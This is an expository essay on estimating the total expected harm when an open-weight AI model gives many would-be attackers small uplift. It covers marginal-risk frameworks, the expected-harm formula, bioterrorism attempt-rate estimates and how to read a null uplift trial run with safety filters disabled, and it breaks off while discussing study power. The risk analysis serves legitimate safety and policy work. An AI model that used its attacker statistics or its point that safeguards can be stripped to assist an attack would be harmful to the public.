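# Estimating the total expected harm when an open-weight AI model helps each of many would-be attackers a little

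## The claim, the terms and the formula

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can remove the safeguards that make such a model refuse harmful requests, that the developer can do little to monitor how people use their copies, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

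Most people who download an open-weight model mean no harm. A few may want to commit fraud, break into a hospital's computers or, very rarely, start an epidemic, and the model may make each of them slightly more likely to succeed. The claim is that these slight increases can add up to a large expected harm, either because a great many people try or because one success would be a catastrophe. The claim matters most when studies comparing people working with and without a model find no significant difference. Such a finding doesn't establish that the release is safe, though it may be. A difference too small for a study of a hundred people to detect can still mean millions of dollars in expected losses a year, or thousands of expected deaths, when it is multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

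### Terms

Uplift is the change in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when the model is available, compared with the tools that person would otherwise use. Researchers measure it in uplift studies, in which one group gets the model, another gets only the baseline tools (usually the internet), and both attempt the same task. A null result is a measured difference that is not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced it. It does not show that uplift is zero. How much it rules out depends on the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that are plausible given the data. A study's power is the chance that a study of its size would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were real.

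Potential attackers are everyone in a population who might attack, most of whom never will. The willingness rate is the share of them who make a serious attempt in a given year. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, calls this the radicalization rate and roughly defines a serious attempt as one that involves at least a month of effort. The number of potential attackers multiplied by the willingness rate gives the number of attempts per year. If the same people try repeatedly, this is also multiplied by the number of attempts per person. The success probability is the chance that one attempt succeeds at every stage and causes the harm in question. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability, usually over a year.

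Using the number of potential attackers in place of the number of attempts makes the estimate far too high. Suppose 30 million people have the training that an attack requires, and one in ten million of them tries it in a given year, which makes three attempts. If a model raises each attempt's probability of success by one percentage point, it adds 0.03 expected successes a year. Multiplying the one point by all 30 million people would give 300,000.

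### Marginal risk, and why it stops short of a total

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing an open model adds beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. For example, an open language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the model's answer has added little. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, December 2023) called the marginal risk of open models the critical question and judged the evidence on it quite limited. Two months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of the idea.

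Their framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who is likely to carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, considers how easily society could defend against any new risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also applied the framework to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because a fine-tuned open model lets unskilled people produce pictures of a specific person. Both judgments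 date from early 2024, and the one on software vulnerabilities in particular should not be applied to today's far more capable models.

Others have since adopted this framework. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk, and Bengio and colleagues defined marginal risk in much the same way a year later. The framework is good, and most of the arithmetic below depends on it, but none of its six steps counts the attackers or calculates total harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it also has no mechanism for trading benefits against risks and leaves out dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

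A per-person comparison doesn't account for how many people make an attempt. If a model raises a novice's chance of succeeding at some fraud from 2.0% to 2.5%, the comparison gives the same result whether ten people a year try or ten thousand. If each success causes $100,000 in losses, ten attempts a year add $5,000 in expected annual losses because of the model, which nobody would restrict a release over. With ten thousand attempts, the model adds $5 million.

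Several later works address this gap. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, distinguish marginal risk from absolute risk, the total amount, and concede that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend on context. They also point out that total risk can grow with the number of users. Their examples are accidents such as bad health advice, but the same multiplication applies to attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, when capability is only the source of a risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that a baseline comparison at release does not settle how much harm could follow, partly because later fine-tuning can weaken a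 model's protections further.

Small increments can also accumulate from one release to the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which developers keep shifting the baseline they compare against and the absolute level of risk rises undetected. If each of ten successive releases raises attackers' success by 5% over the one before, the total increase is 63%, even though each step looks negligible.

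### The formula

Risk analysts had a way to calculate expected harm long before language models existed. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Multiplying probability by consequence for each scenario and adding the products gives the expected damage, which TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* expresses in euros per year. Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security consistently define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences.

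Applied to attackers, the sum runs over groups of people:

$$H=\sum_{g} N_g \, w_g \, p_g \, h_g$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of potential attackers in group $g$, $w_g$ their willingness rate, $p_g$ the success probability of one attempt and $h_g$ the average harm of one success. If people in a group try several times a year, the number of attempts per person goes in as a fifth factor. The release of a model adds

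$$\Delta H = H_{\text{with}} - H_{\text{without}}$$

The "without" term describes what happens when attackers use whatever they would have used if the model had not been released. That may well be another open-weight model, so the term does not assume a world without AI, and it is not zero. Defenders also affect both terms. If they use the released model to find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them, $p_g$ falls and the added harm can be negative.

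Published models follow the same logic but split this product into different factors. Murray and colleagues use four for cyber attacks, and Righetti uses six for bioterrorism.

The formula sums over groups because people differ in skill, and the skilled and the unskilled may not be equally willing to attack. Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt a year at something that a skilled person manages 10% of the time and an unskilled person 0.1% of the time. If one of the attackers is skilled, the expected number of successes is about 0.2 a year. If ten are, it is about 1.1. Multiplying the number of attempts by the average success rate of the whole population would miss this difference.

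Large groups deserve attention even when each member is unlikely to succeed. In epidemiology, *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) showed that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. Mothers under 30 each have little risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, yet they have half of all such children, while mothers of 40 and over have 13%. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that the pattern fails where most cases arise in the high-risk group. That could easily happen with attackers if novices almost never succeed and experts often do.

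A serious objection to multiplying the factors is that they can depend on one another. Homeland-security analysts long used a close relative of the formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted those three as a sound way to break risk into its elements, but concluded that multiplying them is not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk, because the factors are not independent. Attackers choose targets where defences are weak and damage would be high, so a change in one factor changes the others.

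Defining the factors carefully answers part of this objection. Let $p_g$ be the success probability among those who attempt the attack, rather than among everyone in the group, and let $h_g$ be the average harm of the attacks that succeed. Each factor is then conditional on the one before it, and the product gives the expected harm exactly, whether or not the factors are independent. The rest of the objection is practical, and it is considerable. Estimates of $p_g$ usually come from study volunteers, who are not the people who attempt attacks. If the model also changes who attempts attacks or what they aim at, an estimate of $p_g$ made before the release will be for different attackers or different targets.

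### Where the added harm comes from

A release can change more than the success probability. Write $A = N w$ for the attempts per year in one group, and let $\Delta$ mark a change that the release brings about, with the other symbols standing for the values without it. The added harm from that group is then

$$\Delta H = A\,\Delta p\,h \;+\; \Delta A\,p\,h \;+\; A\,p\,\Delta h \;+\; \big(\Delta A\,\Delta p\,h + A\,\Delta p\,\Delta h + \Delta A\,p\,\Delta h + \Delta A\,\Delta p\,\Delta h\big)$$

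The term $A\,\Delta p\,h$ is the harm from higher success, when the same people make the same attempts but more of them succeed. An uplift study gives direct evidence about this term only. The term $\Delta A\,p\,h$ is the harm from more attempts. A model might make attacks easier to attempt or give more people the idea, and Righetti mentions both possibilities for bioterrorism without including them in the estimate. The term $A\,p\,\Delta h$ is the harm from worse outcomes, as when an attacker who would have succeeded anyway does more damage. Even a study that established exactly zero uplift on the task it tested would not show whether the model leads to more attempts or worse outcomes.

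The terms in brackets are interactions, which appear only when at least two things change together. They hardly matter when the changes are small, but they can account for most of the added harm when the factors grow many times over. If a release made attempts ten times as common and success ten times as likely, total harm would rise a hundredfold, from 1 unit to 100. Of the 99 added units, more attempts alone would account for 9, higher success alone for another 9, and the interaction for the other 81. Righetti similarly says that removing more than one barrier to an attack can have a multiplicative effect. Assessors who test each of a model's effects separately, find each tolerable and add them up could therefore be badly wrong about a model with several large effects.

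### Absolute and relative uplift

Absolute uplift is the change in the probability of success, in percentage points. Relative uplift, also called the risk ratio, is the new probability divided by the old one. Going from 1% to 2% is an absolute uplift of one point and a twofold relative uplift. Going from 40% to 41% is also an absolute uplift of one point, but the ratio is only 1.025. Going from 0.001% to 0.002% is a twofold relative uplift, but an absolute uplift of only a thousandth of a point.

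Only the absolute uplift can be multiplied directly by attempts and harm. To estimate the total from a claim that a model "doubles" an attacker's chances, we also need the starting probability. If that probability is $p$ and the risk ratio is $RR$, the absolute uplift is $(RR-1)\,p$.

The ratio is more useful when the baseline harm is already on record. If a type of fraud costs victims $20 million a year, and a model multiplies every attempt's probability of success by 1.25 while changing nothing else, the model adds $5 million a year in expected harm. This calculation doesn't require knowing the number of attempts or their original probability of success. It doesn't work for attacks that have never succeeded, because there is no recorded harm to multiply.

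The choice between the two measures also affects how alarming a result sounds. The ratio can be large because of a handful of people when participants almost never succeed, and it can be near one despite a substantial difference in percentage points when they usually succeed. Reporting both measures with the baseline success rate avoids most of this confusion.

### Two invented examples

Both of the following examples are invented. The numbers are round and describe no real crime or model.

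In a hypothetical example, people attempt a computer fraud 10,000 times a year. Without the model, 2.0% of attempts succeed, and with it, 2.5% do. Each success costs the victim $100,000. The model's release therefore raises successes from 200 to 250 a year and adds $5 million to the baseline annual loss of $20 million. The absolute uplift is 0.5 percentage points, and the relative uplift is a factor of 1.25.

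If the release also raises attempts by a tenth, to 11,000, and the loss per success by a tenth, to $110,000, the total with the model becomes 11,000 × 2.5% × $110,000, or $30.25 million. The added harm more than doubles, to $10.25 million. An analyst who looked only at the success probability would still count $5 million, about half of the added harm. More attempts contribute $2 million, larger losses per success another $2 million, and the interactions among the three changes $1.25 million.

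In the other example, three people a year attempt an attack that would kill 100,000 people if it succeeded. The model raises each attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, so the expected number of additional deaths is 3 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 3,000 a year. This is an average over many years. In about 97 years out of 100 the release causes no additional deaths, and in nearly all the others it causes 100,000.

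The 97 years come from the formula for at least one success. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If the model raises the chance of success on each of three attempts a year from zero to 1%, the chance of at least one success in the year rises from zero to 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3%. The starting point makes little difference here. If the model instead raises the chance per attempt from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one success in the year rises from 2.97% to 5.88%, again about 3 percentage points.

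When $np$ is well below one, the chance of at least one success is close to $np$, so doubling $p$ nearly doubles that chance. With ten attempts at 0.1% each, the chance is 1.0%, and at 0.2% each it is 2.0%. With a thousand attempts, the same doubling raises the chance only from 63% to 86%, because a success was already likely. The expected number of successes doubles in both cases. The formula is not useful in the fraud example, because with 10,000 attempts at 2%, at least one success is practically certain with or without the model. The number of successes matters there instead.

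The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is somewhat doubtful when attackers use the same open-weight model. If a thousand people rely on one model and it gives them all the same wrong answer at the same step, they all fail. For a given average probability of success, this dependence doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it lowers the chance of at least one and raises the chance of many in the same year.

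| (Invented numbers) | Fraud | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 3 |
| Absolute uplift | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | 100,000 deaths |
| Extra successes per year | 50 | 0.03 |
| Added expected harm per year | $5 million | 3,000 deaths |
| Chance that a year brings no extra success | practically nil | about 97% |

The fraud total is large because there are many attackers. Each success does little harm to anyone but its victim, and the total harm each year is roughly what was expected. With 200 successes expected, chance alone would typically move the yearly count by about 14 either way, so an increase of 50 should be visible in good crime statistics, provided that victims report and nothing else changed that year. If the release did more damage than its developer had predicted, people could find out and respond, though they could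 not take the model back.

The mass-casualty total is large because one success is catastrophic, and almost nothing about it is visible in advance. Even over a decade, the chance that the release causes no additional attack is about 74%. Ten years without an additional attack would therefore be the most likely outcome even if the estimate of 3,000 expected deaths a year were exactly right, and people would see the same thing if the model gave attackers no help. This is one reason to report more than the expected value. Paté-Cornell (2025) notes that the probability distribution of the outcomes can itself describe the risk, and two releases with the same expected harm may have very different distributions.

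The phrase "many attackers, each helped a little" also describes different groups in the two examples. In the fraud example, thousands of people are trying. In the mass-casualty example, the many are potential attackers, perhaps the 30 million of the earlier illustration, and only three of them act each year. Expected deaths are proportional to the number of attempts, so they fall from 3,000 a year to about 330 if there is one attempt every three years, and rise to 30,000 if there are thirty attempts a year. The uplift is the same in each case, so even a large uplift study would not narrow that range.

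## Estimating how many people would attempt an attack

There are two ways to estimate $A$, the number of attempts per year. One starts from a population of $N$ potential attackers and multiplies it by their willingness rate $w$. The other starts from $R$, the attempts on record each year, and divides by $d$, the share of all attempts that get into the records:

$$A = N\,w \qquad \text{or} \qquad A = \frac{R}{d}$$

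Records work best for crimes that happen often. Suppose the police record 4,000 attempts at a certain fraud each year, and a survey suggests that one victim in five reports it. That implies about 20,000 attempts a year, without any need to guess how many people are dishonest. Repeat offenders don't distort the estimate, because each attempt is counted separately. This method also suits most cybercrime.

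Records are much less useful for an attack that has hardly ever happened. A few cases over decades give a very uncertain rate, and they are too few to split between skilled and unskilled attackers, whom a model may help by different amounts. An estimate that starts from a population can treat the two groups separately.

The population method depends on the records of past cases more than it seems to, because the willingness rate can itself be estimated from them. In one of several calculations, Righetti takes 13 recorded cases of people pursuing biological agents, assumes that half of them had a science degree, and divides by 21 million graduates over 30 years. The result is 6.5 cases in 630 million person-years (one person-year is one person for one year), or about 0.01 per million person-years. Multiplying this rate by the same 21 million graduates over 30 years returns the original 6.5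 cases. If there had been 42 million graduates, the rate would have been half as high and the number of attempts the same. The size of the population affects the total only when the rate comes from a different population, such as all American adults.

### People with the training and the money

Righetti's estimate is for a "lone wolf" epidemic, in which one to five people, acting without direction from an organisation or state, release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti divides the potential attackers into three groups: people with a PhD in wet-lab (hands-on laboratory) biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. For each group, Righetti starts from American data and multiplies to get an estimate.

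| Step | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans per yearly cohort | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Effective number of cohorts | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share with enough money | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| World total relative to US | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product | about 90,000 | about 23 million | about 190 million |
| Figure adopted | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
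| 90% range | 40,000–400,000 | 10–40 million | 100–400 million |

The number of cohorts would be 45 if everyone of working age counted equally. For the PhDs, it falls to 29 because universities awarded fewer of these degrees in the past, and then to 16 because some older graduates' skills are out of date.

An attacker would need disposable wealth to buy equipment, with the threshold somewhere between $10,000 and $100,000. About 60% of American adults would meet it. Graduates tend to be richer than average, but terrorists tend to be young and therefore poorer. Righetti applies only about half of the adjustment for terrorists' ages, because two of the best-known American cases involved men who were not young. Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom investigators suspected of the 2001 letter attacks, was 55 at the time, and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was between about 35 and 55 during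 his bombing campaign.

Righetti multiplies the US figure by 3.5 to get a world figure, because the US awards about a third of the world's virology doctorates and has about a third of the 2,000 top-ranked universities. Multiplying by 25, the ratio of total populations, would greatly overcount people with these degrees and this much money. Finally, Righetti raises the estimate from roughly 100,000 PhDs to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

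Degrees are an imperfect measure of ability. Counting them leaves out experienced technicians without doctorates and includes many engineers who have never worked in a biology laboratory. Even so, these counts are the least uncertain numbers in the calculation. Estimates of the number of STEM graduates range from 10 to 40 million, a factor of four, and estimates for PhDs vary by a factor of ten. Estimates of willingness to attempt an attack vary by a factor of about a hundred, so a more accurate count of biologists would barely improve the estimate of the total.

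### What the terrorism databases contain

The databases disagree about how common biological attacks are, mostly because they count different things. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) found 33 attacks with biological agents in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019, or about two every three years. They killed nine people and made up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. The number of attacks overstates the number of people involved, because a single suspected perpetrator accounts for many of the American cases.

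A University of Maryland database includes plots and threats as well as attacks, so its counts are higher. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports 123 events in the database involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, or about four a year. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes a later version that runs to 2024. It contains 593 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of those 284 used a biological agent, which is less than one a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts bioterrorism and biocrime at about one recorded incident a year each, and cites other estimates from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. Many of these incidents were hoaxes or threats.

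The estimate needs the number of serious attempts to start an epidemic, and none of these figures measures that. About half of the biological events in the Maryland database involved toxins, which are poisons that do not spread from person to person. Binder records no biological attack or attempted attack with anything other than a toxin since 2011. Purely criminal cases are in a separate database. An analyst who used only the terrorism records would leave out some of the most capable people, because Binder finds that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely uncommon and confined to criminal cases involving insiders.

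Someone therefore has to read the cases and judge whether each attacker would have chosen an epidemic agent if they could have obtained one. Rose Hadshar did this for Righetti, using cases from 1970 to 2024. She found one strong candidate, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. Overall, she estimated about 2.5 cases involving people with STEM degrees. That is 0.002 per million person-years, a fifth of the rate based on the raw count of 13. Carus's older survey of the twentieth century, which Righetti also cites, has 14 cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon of any kind. In eight of those cases, they acquired one.

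### Reference classes for willingness

Because there are so few direct cases, Righetti also looks at other rare acts of violence, how many people hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic, and a survey of experts. The table lists them all in the same unit.

| Reference class | Basis | Per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Past chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear cases | 6.5 in 630 million person-years | 0.01 |
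| The same, after judging each case | 2.5 in about 1.1 billion | 0.002 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president | 32 since 1945 | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6 since 1970, among 333,000 pilots | 0.3 |
| Public mass shootings in the US | 158 from 1976 to 2018 | 0.015 |
| Serial killers in the US | 768 at the 1980s peak, 117 in the early 2010s | 0.3, later 0.05 |
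| People with relevant extreme beliefs who act on them | Calculation from polls and online communities | 0.0005 (0.00003 to 0.008) |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, attackers without expertise | Central answer | 0.1 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters, expert attackers | Central answer | 10 |

Righetti's main text gives a rate of 32 assassination plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million, but the appendix gives one plot per 400 million. The appendix is correct, because an average of 175 million American adults over almost 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years, and 32 plots in 14 billion is one in about 440 million. The main text's figure looks like a slip, and is about 30 to 40 times too high. This matters because Righetti then assumes that attempts at epidemic terrorism are about as frequent as these plots.

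The belief-based figure comes from a chain of guesses. Righetti compares the online communities of apocalyptic, misanthropic and radical environmentalist groups with those of mainstream movements in size, and concludes that perhaps 450,000 Americans might endorse beliefs that could justify an epidemic. Most of them would never act, so Righetti uses better-documented movements to estimate how many would. For example, about one in 6,300 American Muslims who told pollsters that suicide bombing can be justified joined a foreign jihadist organisation in a given year, and the US has about one far-right attack or plot a year for every 22,000 people who consider political murder justified. Righetti applies such rates, assumes that 10% to 50% of the resulting attempts would aim at a pandemic, and arrives at one attempt every ten years in the United States. Righetti considers this too low because some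 attackers have no real ideology.

The survey asked 46 subject-matter experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records what proportion of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. Their answers spanned several orders of magnitude. Two respondents said one in a thousand, which would mean 150 people a year even if it applied only to the biology PhDs. Righetti reasonably suspects that some people misread the question and treats the survey as an upper limit.

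Righetti uses annual rates of 0.3 per million for wet-lab biology PhDs (90% range 0.03 to 3), 0.03 per million for people with STEM bachelor's degrees (0.003 to 0.3) and 0.01 per million for everyone else (0.003 to 0.3). Biologists get the highest rate because they are more likely to think of such an attack and to believe they could carry it out.

These rates look high given the evidence for them. Righetti judges epidemic terrorism to be more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, yet the rate for STEM graduates is twice the American rate of public mass shootings. The appendix averages the methods based on past incidents and on beliefs, and its overall best guess is one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, which is 30 times lower than the 0.03. Attempts that may fail or be abandoned are not quite comparable with shootings that happened, which may justify some of the gap, but probably not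 all of it.

The choice makes a large difference to the number of attempts. Righetti applies the rates only to people who could succeed. If everyone else in each group is equally willing, then the attempts per year are:

$$150{,}000 \times \frac{0.3}{10^6} + 20{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{0.03}{10^6} + 200{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{0.01}{10^6} \approx 0.05 + 0.6 + 2$$

This comes to about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide. People with no relevant degree would make three-quarters of them and would hardly ever succeed. The biology PhDs would make one attempt every 22 years. At the appendix's rate of one in a billion, all three groups together would make about one attempt every four or five years.

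### What an empty record shows

No lone terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. That record covers only a few decades, so it is weaker evidence of a negligible chance than it seems.

Suppose the chance of an event in any one year is $q$. The chance of $n$ years in a row without one is $(1-q)^n$. To find the largest $q$ that is still compatible with an empty record at the usual 95% confidence level, we set this equal to 0.05:

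$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no events in 50 years, $q$ could be as high as 3/50, or 6% a year (5.8% without the approximation).

An annual chance of 6% is about the highest that the record doesn't exclude, and much lower values fit better. But the record provides little basis for choosing among those lower values. If the true chance were 0.1% a year, the probability of 50 years without an event would be 95%. If it were 1% a year, the probability would still be 61%, so two estimates that differ tenfold can both be consistent with the last half-century.

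The rule also works for shorter periods, and for person-years instead of years. The twelve full years from 2012 to 2023 without a recorded non-toxin biological attack are compatible with a rate of up to one every four years. If none of 20 million STEM graduates had seriously tried to cause an epidemic in 50 years, or a billion person-years, their willingness could be no higher than about 0.003 per million. That limit is at the very bottom of Righetti's range and a tenth of the adopted rate of 0.03, so anyone who accepts the adopted rate has to believe that attempts went unnoticed, or that people are more willing now than they were for most of that time.

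The rule assumes that any event would have come to light and that the chance of one stayed the same throughout. An epidemic that killed 10,000 people would certainly come to light, though perhaps not as an attack, but an attempt that someone gave up after six weeks in a garage probably would not. The chance has also changed. For much of the last 50 years, almost nobody could make a virus from its genetic sequence, so those years are poor evidence about who would do it now. If only the last 15 years are relevant, the upper limit rises from 6% to nearly 20%.

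The estimate also depends on whether there have been no attempts or only no successful ones. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 50 years without a success is compatible with as many as six attempts a year.

### Unreported plots, waves and easier targets

Ricin, a plant toxin, is the best example of under-reporting. Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it, which is more than 30 times the public count. Part of the reason is that American state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. Multiplying the appendix's willingness rate of 0.001 per million by 30 gives the adopted rate of 0.03, although that may be a coincidence.

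Such a correction needs care for two reasons. The figure of ten a year is a guess by people who may know things they can't publish, and it concerns a toxin rather than a virus. More importantly, unrecorded plots are probably less likely to succeed than average, because the people behind them gave up early or the police caught them quickly. An analyst who adds 29 unrecorded attempts for every recorded one also has to lower the average success probability, or the expected harm will be much too high.

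Coverage also varies by country. Tin and colleagues point out that a database built on public sources will contain more events from countries with well-developed news media than from countries that restrict reporting. China is an extreme case. According to Binder, all but two of the events that the Chinese authorities reported between 1990 and 2024 took place in 1998, and a single group carried out all the 1998 events.

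Attempts also come in waves, so a long-run average is a poor forecast for any particular year. Binder traces the three large surges in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Conventional terrorism shows a similar pattern. Righetti cites a count of jihadist attacks in the West that rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, half of them by people with no connection to a group. Some studies find that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation, and one heavily publicised biological attack might also lead others to attempt one.

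The COVID-19 pandemic was a partial test of this, since it showed everyone how much harm a virus can do. CTC Sentinel (2022) concluded that the pandemic had probably not changed the threat of bioterrorism much. The pandemic might encourage apocalyptic cults and some extremists on the far right and elsewhere, but was more likely to discourage most other terrorist groups. This is mildly reassuring, although a natural pandemic doesn't show anyone getting away with an attack.

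The hardest error to correct arises because people's willingness to attempt an attack depends on the chance of success. Righetti observes that someone who expects a project to take a year with a 1% chance of working is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and 20%. The time required also has its own effect. From case studies of terrorist plots and the survey, Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out with each doubling of the effort required, so that of those willing to spend one month, 16% would spend six months and 8% a year. If a model cut the work from a year to six months, twice as many people would finish it, even if the model gave them no other help.

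A model that makes attacks easier could therefore raise both $w$ and $p$. Righetti does not formally model this connection, but in the summary table for the scenario where AI gives novices substantial help, the willingness rates double to 0.06 per million for STEM graduates and 0.02 per million for others. That scenario's total may already include some of the harm from additional attempts, so adding a further allowance for it could count that harm twice.

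### Whether mass killers are too few to matter

Very few terrorists try to kill as many people as they can. Most want attention for a cause, and a bomb or an assassination gets it with far less trouble. An epidemic would also kill people on the attacker's own side. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person. Lone attackers usually choose simple plots.

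A more general version of this argument is harder to answer. Many cheap ways to kill large numbers of people require no biology, yet hardly anyone uses them. If such attacks have always been rare because few people want to carry them out, rather than because few know how, then a model that supplies know-how removes an obstacle that wasn't stopping many people.

Critics of this argument usually accept most of it, but point out that the probabilities in question are so low that they don't require many attackers. For example, a release would raise the chance of a severe pandemic by 0.1 percentage points a year if there were one attempt every ten years and the model raised the chance that an attempt succeeds by one percentage point. The attackers would only need to be competent enough for the model's help to make that much difference.

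Righetti reviews 15 case studies, collected by the scholar Phil Torres, of people who apparently wanted to destroy humanity or come close to it, and regards about three as close matches for would-be epidemic terrorists. The most obvious examples are Aum Shinrikyo and Kaczynski, who might both have considered a virus if modern biology had been available to them. From these cases, Righetti infers that between 0.5 and three people with STEM degrees would pursue epidemic terrorism in a generation of 20 years, or one attempt every seven to 40 years. With an uplift of one percentage point per attempt, the added risk is between 0.025 and 0.15 percentage points a year. The claimed 0.1 is within this range, but towards the top.

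The reply shows that rarity alone doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't justify the higher estimates. If the true number of attempts is one every 40 years instead of 2.6 a year, the added harm is about a hundred times smaller. The reply also assumes that the model can meaningfully help the rare person who wants to cause an epidemic. Binder finds that people who pursue these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Raising such a person's chance of success by one percentage point may be hard or easy for a model, and counting attackers can't determine which.

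## Reading an uplift study that found no significant effect

We need experiments to find out whether a model can raise an attacker's chance of success by even one percentage point. The largest such experiment in a biology laboratory found no significant effect. People can easily misread its numbers as proof of safety or as leaving room for a disaster.

### The trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from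 its genetic sequence. The only instruction they received was on safety, plus a short course on using AI. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the work did not know which group it came from.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures. So few people completed the tasks that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

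### What "not significant" means

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable to the models by chance if the models made no difference. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. Here it was 76%, which is high because the AI group did slightly worse. This does not mean there is a 76% chance that the models have no effect.

With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17% of its members, for a significant result (author's calculation). Anything from 6 to 12 completions would have been an improvement, but still reported as "no significant difference".

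The confidence interval is more useful than the p-value. For a difference between two completion rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$, in groups of $n_1$ and $n_0$ people, the textbook formula is

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_0)\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n_0}}$$

Completion rates were 4 of 77 with the model and 5 of 76 without it, a difference of −1.4 ± 7.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +6 (author's calculation). Hong and colleagues use a method that is more accurate for small counts and get −9.9 to +6.9. Both intervals are consistent with the model making novices considerably worse, having no effect, or roughly doubling their completion rate.

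As a ratio, the result is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the upper end by the internet group's observed rate of 6.6% overstates how large the increase could plausibly be. It would put the AI group's true rate at 17%, almost 11 points higher, but the interval for the difference ends at about 7 points. The 6.6% is itself uncertain, and the highest ratios are most plausible when the true baseline is lower than that. For example, true rates of 3% without the models and 6% with them would fit the data tolerably well, and that doubling is a rise of only three points.

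### Power, and how many people a one-point effect needs

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. The internet group completed the tasks only about a third as often as assumed, which reduced the study's power.

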